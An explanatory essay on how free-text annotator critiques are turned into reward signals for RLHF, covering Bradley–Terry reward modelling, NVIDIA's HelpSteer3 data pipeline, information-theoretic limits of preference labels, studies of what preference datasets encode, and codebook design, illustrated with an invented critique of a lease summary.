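# What gets lost when open-ended human feedback is coded into reward

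## How written feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people judge to be good. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to judge answers and use those judgements for training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a second model to imitate it, and training the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

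Annotators, the people who judge a language model's answers, can usually say in a sentence what is wrong with an answer. A free-form written assessment like this is called a critique. Most training methods require a number, a category or a choice between two answers, so a person or program has to convert the critique into one of these. Any information lost in the conversion never reaches the model.

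### From judgements to reward

An annotator may rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. That choice is recorded as a preference label. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supporting data. Many projects also ask how much better the preferred answer was, then discard that information. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred. Ratings can also be converted into preference labels. UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, pairs the top-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

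Developers train a reward model on human judgements to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number as the answer's score. It is usually a language model with a small addition. For example, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and added a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a score.

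Preference labels contain winners and no scores. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The formula gives 0.5 if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and about 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

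Training runs this in reverse. The annotators' choices are known and the scores are not, so the developers adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the pairs. A pair pushes the scores harder when the reward model gave the annotator's pick a lower probability. The push has size 0.12 if that probability was 0.88, and size 0.88 if it was 0.12.

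The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the result, so a reward of 5 means nothing on its own. Similarly, Lambert notes that an answer labeled as chosen need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative.

Next, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and used an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the other three. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. This works well by the usual measures. Training with their best reward model raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which another language model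 judges the answers.

Annotators take no part in that last stage. The reward model stands in for all of them, and it can learn only as much of their reasoning as the labels record. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book describes preferences as multidimensional and "squashed into one number".

### The lease critique

Suppose a tenant asks a language model for a summary of a lease, reads it, and writes:

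> "It's clear and I'd use it, but it says 30 days' notice when the lease says 60, and it doesn't mention the deposit. A lawyer would catch that, but I wouldn't."

The tenant is invented, but the critique is of an ordinary kind, and there is a good deal in it:

- praise ("Clear, and I'd use it");
- an error, with its location and its correction (the notice period is 60 days, not 30);
- an omission (the deposit);
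- a condition about the reader (a lawyer would notice, this tenant would not);
- a hint of severity.

Severity is the hardest of these to point to, because the tenant never uses a word like "serious". A reader has to infer it from the beginning and end of the critique together, which imply that someone who used the summary without spotting its mistake could give notice a month too late. The tenant did spot the mistake, presumably by checking the lease, but the remark is about someone who relies on the summary alone. It is also unclear whether "that" refers to the notice period, the deposit or both.

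The tenant then sees a second summary, which is stiffer and longer, gives 60 days and mentions the deposit. The tenant prefers it, and the preference label records that choice. A tenant who simply liked a formal tone would have produced the same label.

### Five steps from critique to reward

To get more than that out of the critique, somebody has to process the text. The full process has five steps. The weights in the fourth step are invented for this example, but any scheme needs weights.

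| Step | Input | Output for the lease critique |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The prompt, the answer and the annotator's opinion of it | The three sentences above |
| Dividing into units | The critique | Four stretches of text: the praise, the wrong notice period, the missing deposit, the remark about lawyers |
| Coding | The units and a codebook | "Praise", "factual error", "omission", "other" |
| Combining | The codes and a weight for each | +1 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −2 |
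| Training | Such numbers for many answers | A reward model, and then a language model trained on its scores |

A code is a category, such as "factual error", that a coder assigns to a stretch of text in a critique. The coder can be a person or a model. A unit is the stretch of text that receives a code, which can be a whole critique, a sentence or a single claim. The codebook lists the codes and the rules for applying them.

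The table shows that the 60 survives writing and division but is lost in coding, which turns it into "factual error". From then on, a summary that misspelt the landlord's name would look the same as one that could cost the tenant a month's rent. The remark about lawyers has no effect on the reward, because this codebook has no specific code for it and "other" has a weight of zero. A codebook with a code for severity would have kept some of it.

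Developers can train the reward model to predict the −2 itself, or they can compare it with the number for another answer to the same prompt, record which is higher, and use the Bradley–Terry formula as before. An annotator who only picks the better answer goes through much the same steps of dividing, coding and weighing, but does so mentally, without recording them.

Social scientists have long practised the middle steps in what they call content analysis, the systematic sorting of what texts contain into categories. By the end of the nineteenth century, researchers were measuring how many newspaper columns went to each subject, and in the twentieth, Harold Lasswell and Bernard Berelson gave the field its quantitative form. Researchers have since coded speeches, party manifestos, medical records and answers to open survey questions. The survey answers are probably the most similar to critiques.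 Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which a reader can take at face value, from latent content, which needs interpretation. In the lease critique, the wrong notice period is manifest and the severity is latent.

### HelpSteer3

Critiques are scarce in public data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that most preference datasets contain only labels. One large exception is NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, released in March 2025, which pairs preference labels with human critiques.

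*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes its prompts from people's chatbot conversations in two public collections, ShareGPT and WildChat. Two language models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries, recruited through the contractors Scale AI and Translated, judged the answers. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees and programming questions to people with software experience. Three to five annotators worked on each task. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model.

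Each annotator wrote a critique of each answer in English, using 2 to 10 sentences and 50 to 250 words. The first sentence had to rate the answer on a five-level scale: "The response is not helpful", or slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The guidelines told annotators to avoid first-person statements, vague remarks, lists and any reference to the other answer. Annotators also compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words.

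The resulting dataset has 40,476 pairs with preferences, and critiques of 81,642 answers, with up to three critiques per answer. Critiques average 438 characters, or roughly 70 words. Those on programming are longer (519 characters), and those on tasks in other languages are shorter (339). For each task, NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another and dropped the task if even those differed widely, reasoning that a large disagreement usually means somebody missed something. That is often a fair guess, but the filtering makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

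The lease critique would not have met NVIDIA's guidelines. It has 29 words, lacks the required opening phrase and uses the first person twice. NVIDIA also told annotators to skip requests for legal advice, and a lease summary might have fallen under that rule. An annotator who followed the guidelines could still have reported the wrong notice period and the missing deposit, but would have had to cut "I wouldn't" or replace it with a statement about readers in general.

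### What happens to the text

Written feedback often never becomes part of the training signal. NVIDIA publishes a small program that prepares the HelpSteer3 dataset for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) shows that the program passes on only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. It treats "slightly better" and "much better" the same, drops the annotators' short reasons, and never loads the part of the dataset with the longer critiques. If the annotators' average is a tie, the program enters the same answer as both winner and loser, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

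An example in *HelpSteer 3*, NVIDIA's description of the dataset, shows some of what this discards. A user had asked for a JavaScript program that scrambles text according to a set of rules. One annotator found a mistake in the first answer, which inserted the first letter of the reversed word where the user wanted the first letter of the original. Another called the same code fully correct, because the request was ambiguous about which letter to use. A third complained that the code neither reversed the words nor enforced a 20-word limit, although it does both. The first annotator had found either a real error or an ambiguity, depending on how one reads the request, and the third was wrong. Their preference scores for the pair were −1, −3 and −2, which average to −2 and count as a win for the first answer.

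People can also do the coding. NVIDIA's guidelines gave annotators a set of checkboxes for each answer, including "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". The tenant would presumably tick both. Strictly speaking, the annotators were coding the answer, not the critique. In classical content analysis, a separate coder reads the text and applies the codebook to it. This costs more, and the coder has to work out what the writer meant. But the coder can later apply a better codebook to old critiques, whereas checkboxes record only the problems that were listed on the form.

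The third possibility is to give the job to a model. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, NVIDIA's researchers had a language model check each annotator's written justification, one factor at a time, for discussion of correctness, verbosity, politeness and so on. Factors close to NVIDIA's rating categories came up in 90.1% of the justifications, and matters of style in 5.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that annotators had followed the advice to judge substance. That may be right, but the advice might also have led annotators to leave style out of their reasons while still being swayed by it.

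Wang and colleagues at Alibaba turned coded feedback into reward, whereas that study used its codes only to describe the data. Their reward model writes a critique before it gives a verdict. A language model extracts the core points from this critique and from the human critique in HelpSteer3, then measures how much they overlap. If the verdict is right and the overlap is above one half, the generated critique earns a bonus. The researchers tested the overlap measure on 49 generated critiques that they had marked correct or incorrect by hand. The version they adopted classified 86% of them correctly, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

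### Reliable codes that miss the point

Whoever does the coding, the result can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or the same coder at different times, assign the same codes to the same material. Validity is the degree to which a code records what the annotator meant. Coding can be reliable without being valid, since coders may all misread a comment in the same way.

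To see what annotators cared about, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA listed words for each of five attributes and counted the justifications that contained any of them. "Accurate", "wrong" and "missing" count towards correctness, for example, and "clear", "confusing" and "relevant" towards coherence. By this count, 49.4% of justifications concern correctness and 49.5% concern coherence.

Only one word in the lease critique, "clear", matches the lists, so the critique is coded only as "coherence". It will receive that code every time, so the reliability is perfect. The code is accurate, since the tenant did praise the summary's clarity, but it misses the tenant's complaint about a wrong notice period and a missing deposit. "30 days' notice when the lease says 60" contains no word on the correctness list. This matters less for NVIDIA's purpose, because the researchers used the measure for rough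 totals over some 40,000 pairs and describe it as missing many cases but usually being right about those it finds. A reward based on the measure would credit the summary for being clear without penalizing it for the mistakes.

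## How much of a critique a label can keep

A word list that picks up "clear" but misses a complaint about a wrong notice period loses part of the critique. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures such losses in bits. One of its theorems implies that if any step between critique and reward discards information about what the annotator wants, later steps cannot restore it from what is left.

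### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before observing it. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. The suit of a playing card has 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of four equally likely suits.

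Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a second observation removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Learning that a card is red leaves two of the four suits possible, hearts and diamonds, so the colour carries 1 bit about the suit.

In a simplified version of the lease example, a summary has exactly one defect, and four are equally likely: a wrong notice period, a wrong rent, no mention of the deposit, or no mention of pets. The defect that the tenant wants fixed, W, therefore has an entropy of 2 bits. The tenant writes that the summary gives 30 days' notice when the lease gives 60. This critique, F, identifies the defect, so it carries 2 bits about W. The coder assigns "factual error". A wrong rent would have received the same code, so the code, C, carries only 1 bit. With a weight of −2 for factual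 errors and −1 for omissions, the reward, R, still distinguishes the two codes and keeps that 1 bit. If the developer had weighted both at −1, every summary would get the same reward, and R would carry no information about W.

### The data-processing inequality

The figures in this example can only fall or stay level from one step to the next, and the same is true in general:

I(W;F) ≥ I(W;C) ≥ I(W;R)

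This is the data-processing inequality. The reason is that the information in the critique splits into a part that the codes keep and a part that they drop:

I(W;F) = I(W;C) + I(W;F|C)

The last term is how much someone who already had the codes could still learn about W from the critique. It cannot be negative, so C never carries more information about W than F does. In the lease example the equation is 2 = 1 + 1, and the lost bit distinguishes a wrong notice period from a wrong rent. Merging "factual error" with "omission" would lose the other bit too, although coders would agree more often.

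The inequality applies only when the coder learns about the annotator's wishes solely through the critique. Suppose the tenant had written "the second paragraph is wrong". A coder who sees only this knows that there is an error but not which one, so the critique carries 1 bit. A coder who also opens the summary finds that the second paragraph is about notice, assigns "wrong notice period", and ends up with 2 bits. The extra bit comes from the summary, so the inequality now applies to the critique and the summary taken together. General knowledge of English or leases does not break the condition, since it contains nothing about this tenant. The condition fails for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 checkboxes, because the annotators who tick them know what they want without reading their own critiques.

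The trained reward model is also outside the chain. R comes from one critique, whereas the reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about what people like. The inequality limits what the feedback can contribute, but the finished model may contain more information than that.

### One bit per label, or less

A preference label has two possible values, so its entropy, and therefore the information it can carry about anything else, is at most 1 bit. It carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely to win and the annotator makes no mistakes. Finer scales have higher limits: 2.3 bits for a rating from 1 to 5, 2.6 for HelpSteer3's six-point comparison, and 3 for the eight-point scale that Anthropic's early annotators used. Recording only the winner from the eight-point scale lowers the limit from 3 bits to 1.

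Noise lowers it further. Suppose that two annotators judge the same pairs and agree on 72% of them. Assume that each pair has a right answer, that either answer is equally likely to be the right one, and that each annotator misses it with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.72

This gives e ≈ 0.17. (The other solution, 0.83, describes annotators who nearly always pick the worse answer.) Writing H(e) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities e and 1 − e, a label then carries

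1 − H(0.17) ≈ 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits

about which answer is better. It carries less about the other annotator's label, 1 − H(0.28) ≈ 0.14 bits, because two sets of mistakes come between them.

These figures depend a good deal on the assumptions. If the annotators were certain about 44% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would again agree on 72%, since 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72. But a label would then carry 0.44 bits on average, provided the developer knew which pairs were easy. If both annotators are biased towards long answers, they will agree even when they are wrong, and 72% agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. The annotators may also want different things, in which case neither has made a mistake, and each label may perfectly record its annotator's choice.

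### In defence of labels

Much of a critique's text has nothing to do with reward, so a label can hold less than the full text and still keep what matters. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, which puts the lease critique at around 100 bits. Most of those bits encode wording. Another tenant could write "Notice is 60 days, not 30, and where's the deposit?" and want exactly the same corrections. The 100 bits are H(F), the entropy of the text, and I(W;F) may be a small fraction of that. If a codebook drops the wording but keeps every distinction that ought to affect the reward, the dropped term I(W;F|C) is zero and the coding loses nothing relevant to reward.

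I think this reply is correct, but it assumes that whoever wrote the codebook knew which distinctions mattered, and nobody can check that from the codes alone.

A label can also be enough for a narrow purpose. If a landlord only wants to know which of two summaries to send out, one accurate label is all they need. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) suggests that two-valued feedback may even work better for mathematical proofs, where a step is either right or wrong. When the researchers asked annotators to explain their judgements of two short answers to a simple factual question, the explanations added little beyond which answer was correct. Reusing a label is riskier, because one that was good enough for choosing a summary may be a poor guide to writing the next.

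One argument for labels is that they are cheap to collect, and many together can recover what each one omits. If annotators err 17% of the time independently, the majority verdict of three is wrong about 8% of the time, and that of five about 4%. One label cannot show whether the tenant chose the second summary for its accuracy or its formal tone, but labels on a thousand pairs in which accuracy and tone vary separately can show which usually decides the choice. The totals can even show the strength of a preference, since the Bradley–Terry formula turns a higher win rate into a wider gap between scores.

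Some experimental evidence supports this. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) studied the same ambiguity with 899 participants, who each made 20 choices, either between actions in a moral dilemma or between films. After each choice, some participants saw what a model had inferred about them on three named features, such as "emotional depth", and could correct it.

On the dilemmas, the corrections raised the model's accuracy on unseen choices by 4.5 percentage points when participants could accept or delete each inference, and by 2.3 points when they could change it on a five-level scale. On films, the scale added 2.6 points and accepting or deleting added nothing. The advantage over the model that learned from choices alone was largest after the first few choices and disappeared as choices accumulated.

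That is what the argument from quantity predicts, but the setting was fairly easy. The model had to learn ten weights for one person, and participants could comment only on features it already had names for. Chatbot answers seem harder, since fifteen named features captured only 6% of the variation among them, whereas ten captured about 15% among the dilemmas and among the films. Labels on chatbot answers would probably take much longer to catch up.

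### What more labels cannot recover

Some information stays out of reach however many labels a developer collects. Suppose that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where x₁ might be 1 if a summary mentions the deposit and 0 if it does not. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + w₂(x₂ᴬ − x₂ᴮ) + …

If both summaries omit the deposit, the first bracket is zero and w₁ disappears, so a label on that pair gives no information about how much tenants care about the deposit. If every pair in the dataset is like this, collecting more labels doesn't help. A single critique could, because a tenant can complain about something that neither summary contains.

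Labels also cannot separate the effects of features that always vary together. If the summary with the right notice period is the longer one in every pair, the labels show the combined effect of accuracy and length but not how much each contributes. More pairs like these will not help, but a few with short, accurate summaries would.

Because only the differences between answers count, a dataset in which every answer is bad can look the same as one in which every answer is good. A 73% win rate might mean that everybody slightly prefers one answer, or that 73% of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the other. If each annotator judges only one pair, the labels are not enough to tell these cases apart.

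### What the labels in seven datasets contain

Researchers cannot compute I(W;F) directly because W is in the annotator's head. But they can measure how well a list of readable features explains a set of existing labels. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a short list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the input from that list.

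The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. An autoencoder then has to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. This restriction pushes it towards differences that recur across the dataset, such as one answer having bullet points. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature.

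GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results do not correlate with the feature's actual values. The researchers use the labels only in the last step, to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the answer's length constant.

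The datasets are LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots; Anthropic's HH-RLHF; PRISM and Community Alignment, which both asked people to start conversations about values; Reddit comments with their upvotes; PKU-SafeRLHF; and the data for the open model Tulu 3. A few of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
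| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The datasets often conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

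PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but their labels record opinions about different things because the answers varied in different ways. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset. The researchers could have seen this in the answers before paying for any labels.

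The result on sustainability shows how a label without a reason can mislead. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant remarks. In one example, a user asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or thrift shopping to reduce waste. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. An annotator could have given the reason in a short critique, but a reward model trained on the labels might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

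On LMArena, the dislike of refusals comes largely from pairs in which one chatbot declined a toxic request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would achieve 25%), and its other scores hardly changed.

#### The 84% and the 67%

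To see how much the features explain, the researchers used them to predict which answer won. They scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model they trained on the same labels, starting from Llama-3.2-3B, averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. They achieved 84% of the gain of a simpler predictor that used all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference.

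Results varied widely around the averages. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that the features reached 93% of the reward model's gain on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

Both baselines learn from the labels, so 67% is a share of what is predictable about the labels. Neither figure measures how much of an annotator's opinion survives, because anything the labels never recorded is missing from both sides of the comparison. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate the labels there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The tenant's main complaint is about correctness too. Two summaries that differ only in whether they have "30" or "60" would have very similar embeddings, so I would not expect this method to detect the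 difference.

#### Matching features to written explanations

Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, which allows a more direct test. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four features active for that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. One annotator chose a cycling itinerary because its list format made the route easier to follow, which matched the feature "presents information as an itemized list". In another case, the annotator praised a plot outline for its structure, but the strongest feature was about time management, so GPT-5 counted no match.

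The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features correspond to things people notice, but weaker evidence that anyone could infer annotators' reasons from the labels. The features come from the answers alone. The judge ignored direction, so praise for a discussion of AI would match "does not discuss AI". A match on one feature also counts in full, even if the annotator gave three other reasons, and about 40% of the explanations mentioned none of the four features.

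### Reconstructing labels from written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses labels into sentences. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to start from the labels and find the constitution of at most n principles with which a language model reproduces as many of those labels as possible.

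The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair and its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and answers that it favours the first text, favours the second, or is not relevant.
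5. The program ranks the principles by correct minus incorrect votes, drops those that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the top n.

The test is to give a language model the finished constitution and have it label pairs that weren't used to write it. This is a practical way to measure what a set of codes has kept, since whatever the principles lost will show up as wrong labels.

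On human judgements from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. This is weak evidence about the principles, because GPT-4o already shares most people's preferences. So the researchers reversed all the labels. Without a constitution, GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of them. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. Agreement was 61% in a repetition with 324 pairs in each set.

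The principles had clearly captured something, but they left about a third of the labels unexplained. The 66% agreement looks more modest in bits. If errors are symmetric and both labels are equally common, it corresponds to roughly 0.08 bits per label. Agreement of 27% gives more information, about 0.16 bits, because anyone who knew the labels were reversed could invert GPT-4o's answers and be right 73% of the time.

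Findeis and colleagues caution that several quite different constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and that a principle that predicts the labels need not be one the annotators followed. Some constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. Presumably few annotators wanted redundancy. They may have wanted complete answers, which tend to be longer, and the labels alone do not distinguish these preferences.

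The choice of method also matters. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena.

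### When ratings and rankings conflict

If labels faithfully recorded what annotators want, the kind of label a developer collects should not matter much. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7. A different group of 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item, converted the ratings into rankings, and compared these with the second group's choices.

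The two methods conflicted on 59.4% of the pairs when humans gave the feedback, and on 58% of some 42,000 pairs when GPT-3.5 did. Most of the human conflicts were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners on 14.2% of the pairs, which is about a third of the 41.5% on which both picked a winner.

Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of the conflict between the two must be ordinary disagreement. On the ranking task, a fourth annotator matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The experiment therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of asking for a rating or a ranking from the effect of who answered. GPT-3.5's conflicts are harder to explain as disagreement between annotators, though it gave so many answers a 5 or a 6 that its ratings often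 tied.

The written explanations are more revealing than the percentages. For 50 further instructions, the researchers asked annotators to explain their judgements. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one because it made more sense and the other because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5. They gave the second 2, 1 and 2 because it was far too long and repeated the names too often.

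These judgements contradict each other as labels, but the explanations behind them are compatible. Both answers broke the instructions, and the second broke more of them but was more entertaining to read. People who saw one answer at a time checked it against the instructions, while those who saw two looked for a difference between them. A developer with only the labels would mistake these two separate opinions for noise.

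The difference carries through to training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. They then measured how often people preferred the chosen answer to one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When judges compared answers side by side, the ranking-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When judges rated answers one at a time, the ranking-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5, which slightly reversed the order. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same kind of label may never notice what that label leaves out.

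## Dividing critiques into units and writing the codebook

Written reasons can explain judgements that look contradictory as labels, but nobody can read all 80,000 of HelpSteer3's critiques. Before coders can sort them, somebody has to decide which stretches of text to code and what the codes are. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data* is a chapter on the codebooks of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. It argues that coding always loses some information, but that researchers can often control and shape the loss.

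### Whole critiques, sentences or claims

The lease critique has two sentences. Suppose the codebook has the four codes used earlier, and each unit receives exactly one.

| Unit | Codes | What this choice drops |
|---|---|---|
| Whole critique | "Factual error" | The praise, the missing deposit and the remark about lawyers |
| Sentence | "Factual error", "other" | The praise and the missing deposit |
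| Claim | "Praise", "factual error", "omission", "other" | The connections between the claims |

A coder who treats the critique as one unit has to pick its most important point, presumably the notice period. Dividing it into sentences helps little, because the tenant put the praise, the error and the omission in the same sentence. Dividing it into claims separates all three, but "A lawyer would catch that, but I wouldn't" then makes little sense, since "that" refers to something in the previous sentence. The coder also loses the severity, because a reader can infer it only from the beginning and end of the critique together.

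A partial remedy is to let coders assign codes to single claims while looking at the whole critique, the summary and the lease. Content analysts call the text that receives a code the recording unit, and the larger text that the coder may consult the context unit. In *Coding Verbal Data*, a talk to survey researchers, the content analysis theorist Krippendorff explains that answers to open questions turned out to be far harder to code than the speeches and diaries content analysts usually study, because the answers are short and a coder has little besides the question to resolve an ambiguity. Critiques are also short, but they come with a prompt and an answer that coders can consult if the developer passes them on.

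Survey answers are easier to divide because each belongs to a question, whereas free-flowing text has no such divisions. Punctuation marks the sentences, but the tenant could have put a full stop after "I'd use it" without changing the meaning, and coding by sentence would then have kept the praise. Nothing marks the claims. "It's clear and I'd use it" might be one claim or two, since people can find a summary clear and still not use it. "It says 30 days' notice when the lease says 60" contains one claim about the summary and another about the lease.

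Coders can therefore disagree before they have assigned a single code, and the disagreement can reach the reward. With the earlier weights, which give +1 for praise, a coder who takes the opening as one claim arrives at −2, as before. A coder who splits it into "it's clear" and "I'd use it" arrives at

+1 + 1 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1

Two coders can give every word of a critique the same code and still produce different rewards, because they divide the critique into different numbers of units and each unit counts toward the reward. For the same reason, an annotator who makes one complaint twice will double the penalty. The developer can prevent both problems by counting each code at most once per critique, but a summary with three factual errors will then score the same as a summary with one.

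Different divisions also make agreement hard to measure, because one coder's five units do not line up with another's four. Many projects have one person divide the text and then give everyone the same units. That makes the codes easy to compare but hides the possibility that someone else would have divided the text differently. It is safer to test the division separately by having two people mark the boundaries in the same sample. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) place this step before the codebook in their guidelines for psychologists, *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, and ask researchers to show that they can identify units reliably.

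Larger units avoid most boundary disputes but can be harder to code consistently. The survey methodologists Frederick Conrad and Mick Couper studied 32,362 descriptions of people's jobs from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of the American labour force. Two coders had independently classified each description. Conrad's abstract for ANES's *Conference on Optimal Coding of Open-Ended Survey Data* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, coders agreed less on long descriptions than on short ones. A likely reason is that a long description suggests several plausible codes when the coder may choose only one. HelpSteer3's critiques average about 70 words, so coders who had to give each a single code would probably face the same difficulty.

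### Writing the entries

Codes can come from theory or from the data. A developer who starts from theory lists the qualities of a good answer before reading any critiques. This makes datasets easier to compare, and the list can include problems missing from the first sample. But annotators may raise points that the developer didn't anticipate, such as "a lawyer would catch that". A developer who starts from the data reads a sample of critiques, notes every point that annotators make and groups similar ones. After reading a hundred critiques of legal summaries, the developer might well create a code for mistakes that only an expert would notice. But the codes depend on the sample, and another developer could group the same remarks differently.

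At the ANES conference, the political scientist David RePass recommended building each set of codes for one question only, with separate codes for positive and negative answers. For critiques, that would mean one codebook for summaries and another for programming, each with separate codes for "clear" and "unclear". NVIDIA's word lists put "clear" and "confusing" under the same attribute, so the totals mix praise with complaints. With a different codebook for each task, however, a developer can no longer compare summaries with programs.

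Each code then needs an entry that a stranger could apply. A typical entry for the lease example might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Code | Factual error |
| Definition | According to the critique, the answer states something false or contradicts the document it summarises |
| Use it when | The annotator reports a wrong figure, name, date or statement, even without a word like "wrong" |
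| Do not use it when | The answer only leaves something out (use "omission"), or the annotator merely disagrees with an opinion |
| Clear example | "It says 30 days' notice when the lease says 60" |
| Borderline example | "It makes the deposit sound optional" (use this code if the lease requires a deposit) |

With the phrase "even without a word like 'wrong'", the code would cover the complaint that NVIDIA's word lists missed. The rule for when not to use the code is just as important because it separates "factual error" from "omission".

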